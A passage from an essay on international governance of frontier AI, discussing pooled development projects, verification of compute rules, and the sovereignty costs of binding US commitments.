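The same AI race could strain all three, so in practice their fates would not be independent. Joint control would also mean little if one member owned most of the chips and kept them at home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an allied public-private partnership to develop frontier AI, with an international agency to monitor national rules. The United States would lead the partnership, so allies would still depend heavily on American politics unless they held some of the hardware.

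Pooled projects are at least easy to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could verify them today, because members can see how a shared institution uses its resources. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched on core national interests. An international project for all frontier AI would be far more ambitious, and Aarne and Petrie call it a significant political ask.

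### What binding would cost

Defenders of presidential control would object that these measures work by taking decisions away from people whom voters elect. A president who inherits chips in foreign hands, or hardware rules that need foreign signatures, can't change policy even with a mandate. Treaties also bind later governments, but those governments can usually withdraw. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and that it isn't obvious it should. They also worry that once America can bind itself, rivals will demand promises that go well beyond respecting their survival.

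The objection is weaker if the alternative is a serious risk of war, and it applies less to some measures than to others. Sharing chips with an ally limits future presidents no more than selling chips would, but giving a foreign government the ability to shut down American military data centres would limit future presidents a great deal. A false alarm could also leave the country defenceless.

The promises that rivals need most are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, but that checking AI-enabled weapons in detail would remain very difficult. Inspectors who learn enough to confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let a state prove it is following a rule without exposing such secrets. These tools would not rule out a hidden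 project using undeclared chips.

Strong commitments can also lock in bad terms. Rules written in 2027 might cap the wrong kind of computing, or stop a country from running a system it needed to contain a new pathogen. Members could agree to revise the rules, but one that benefited from the mistake could refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing a baseline of small-scale computing and models already judged safe, which would limit the damage from bad rules or their abuse. States could also let the rules expire after ten years unless members renewed them, but this would be less reassuring to a rival that expected America's lead to last longer.
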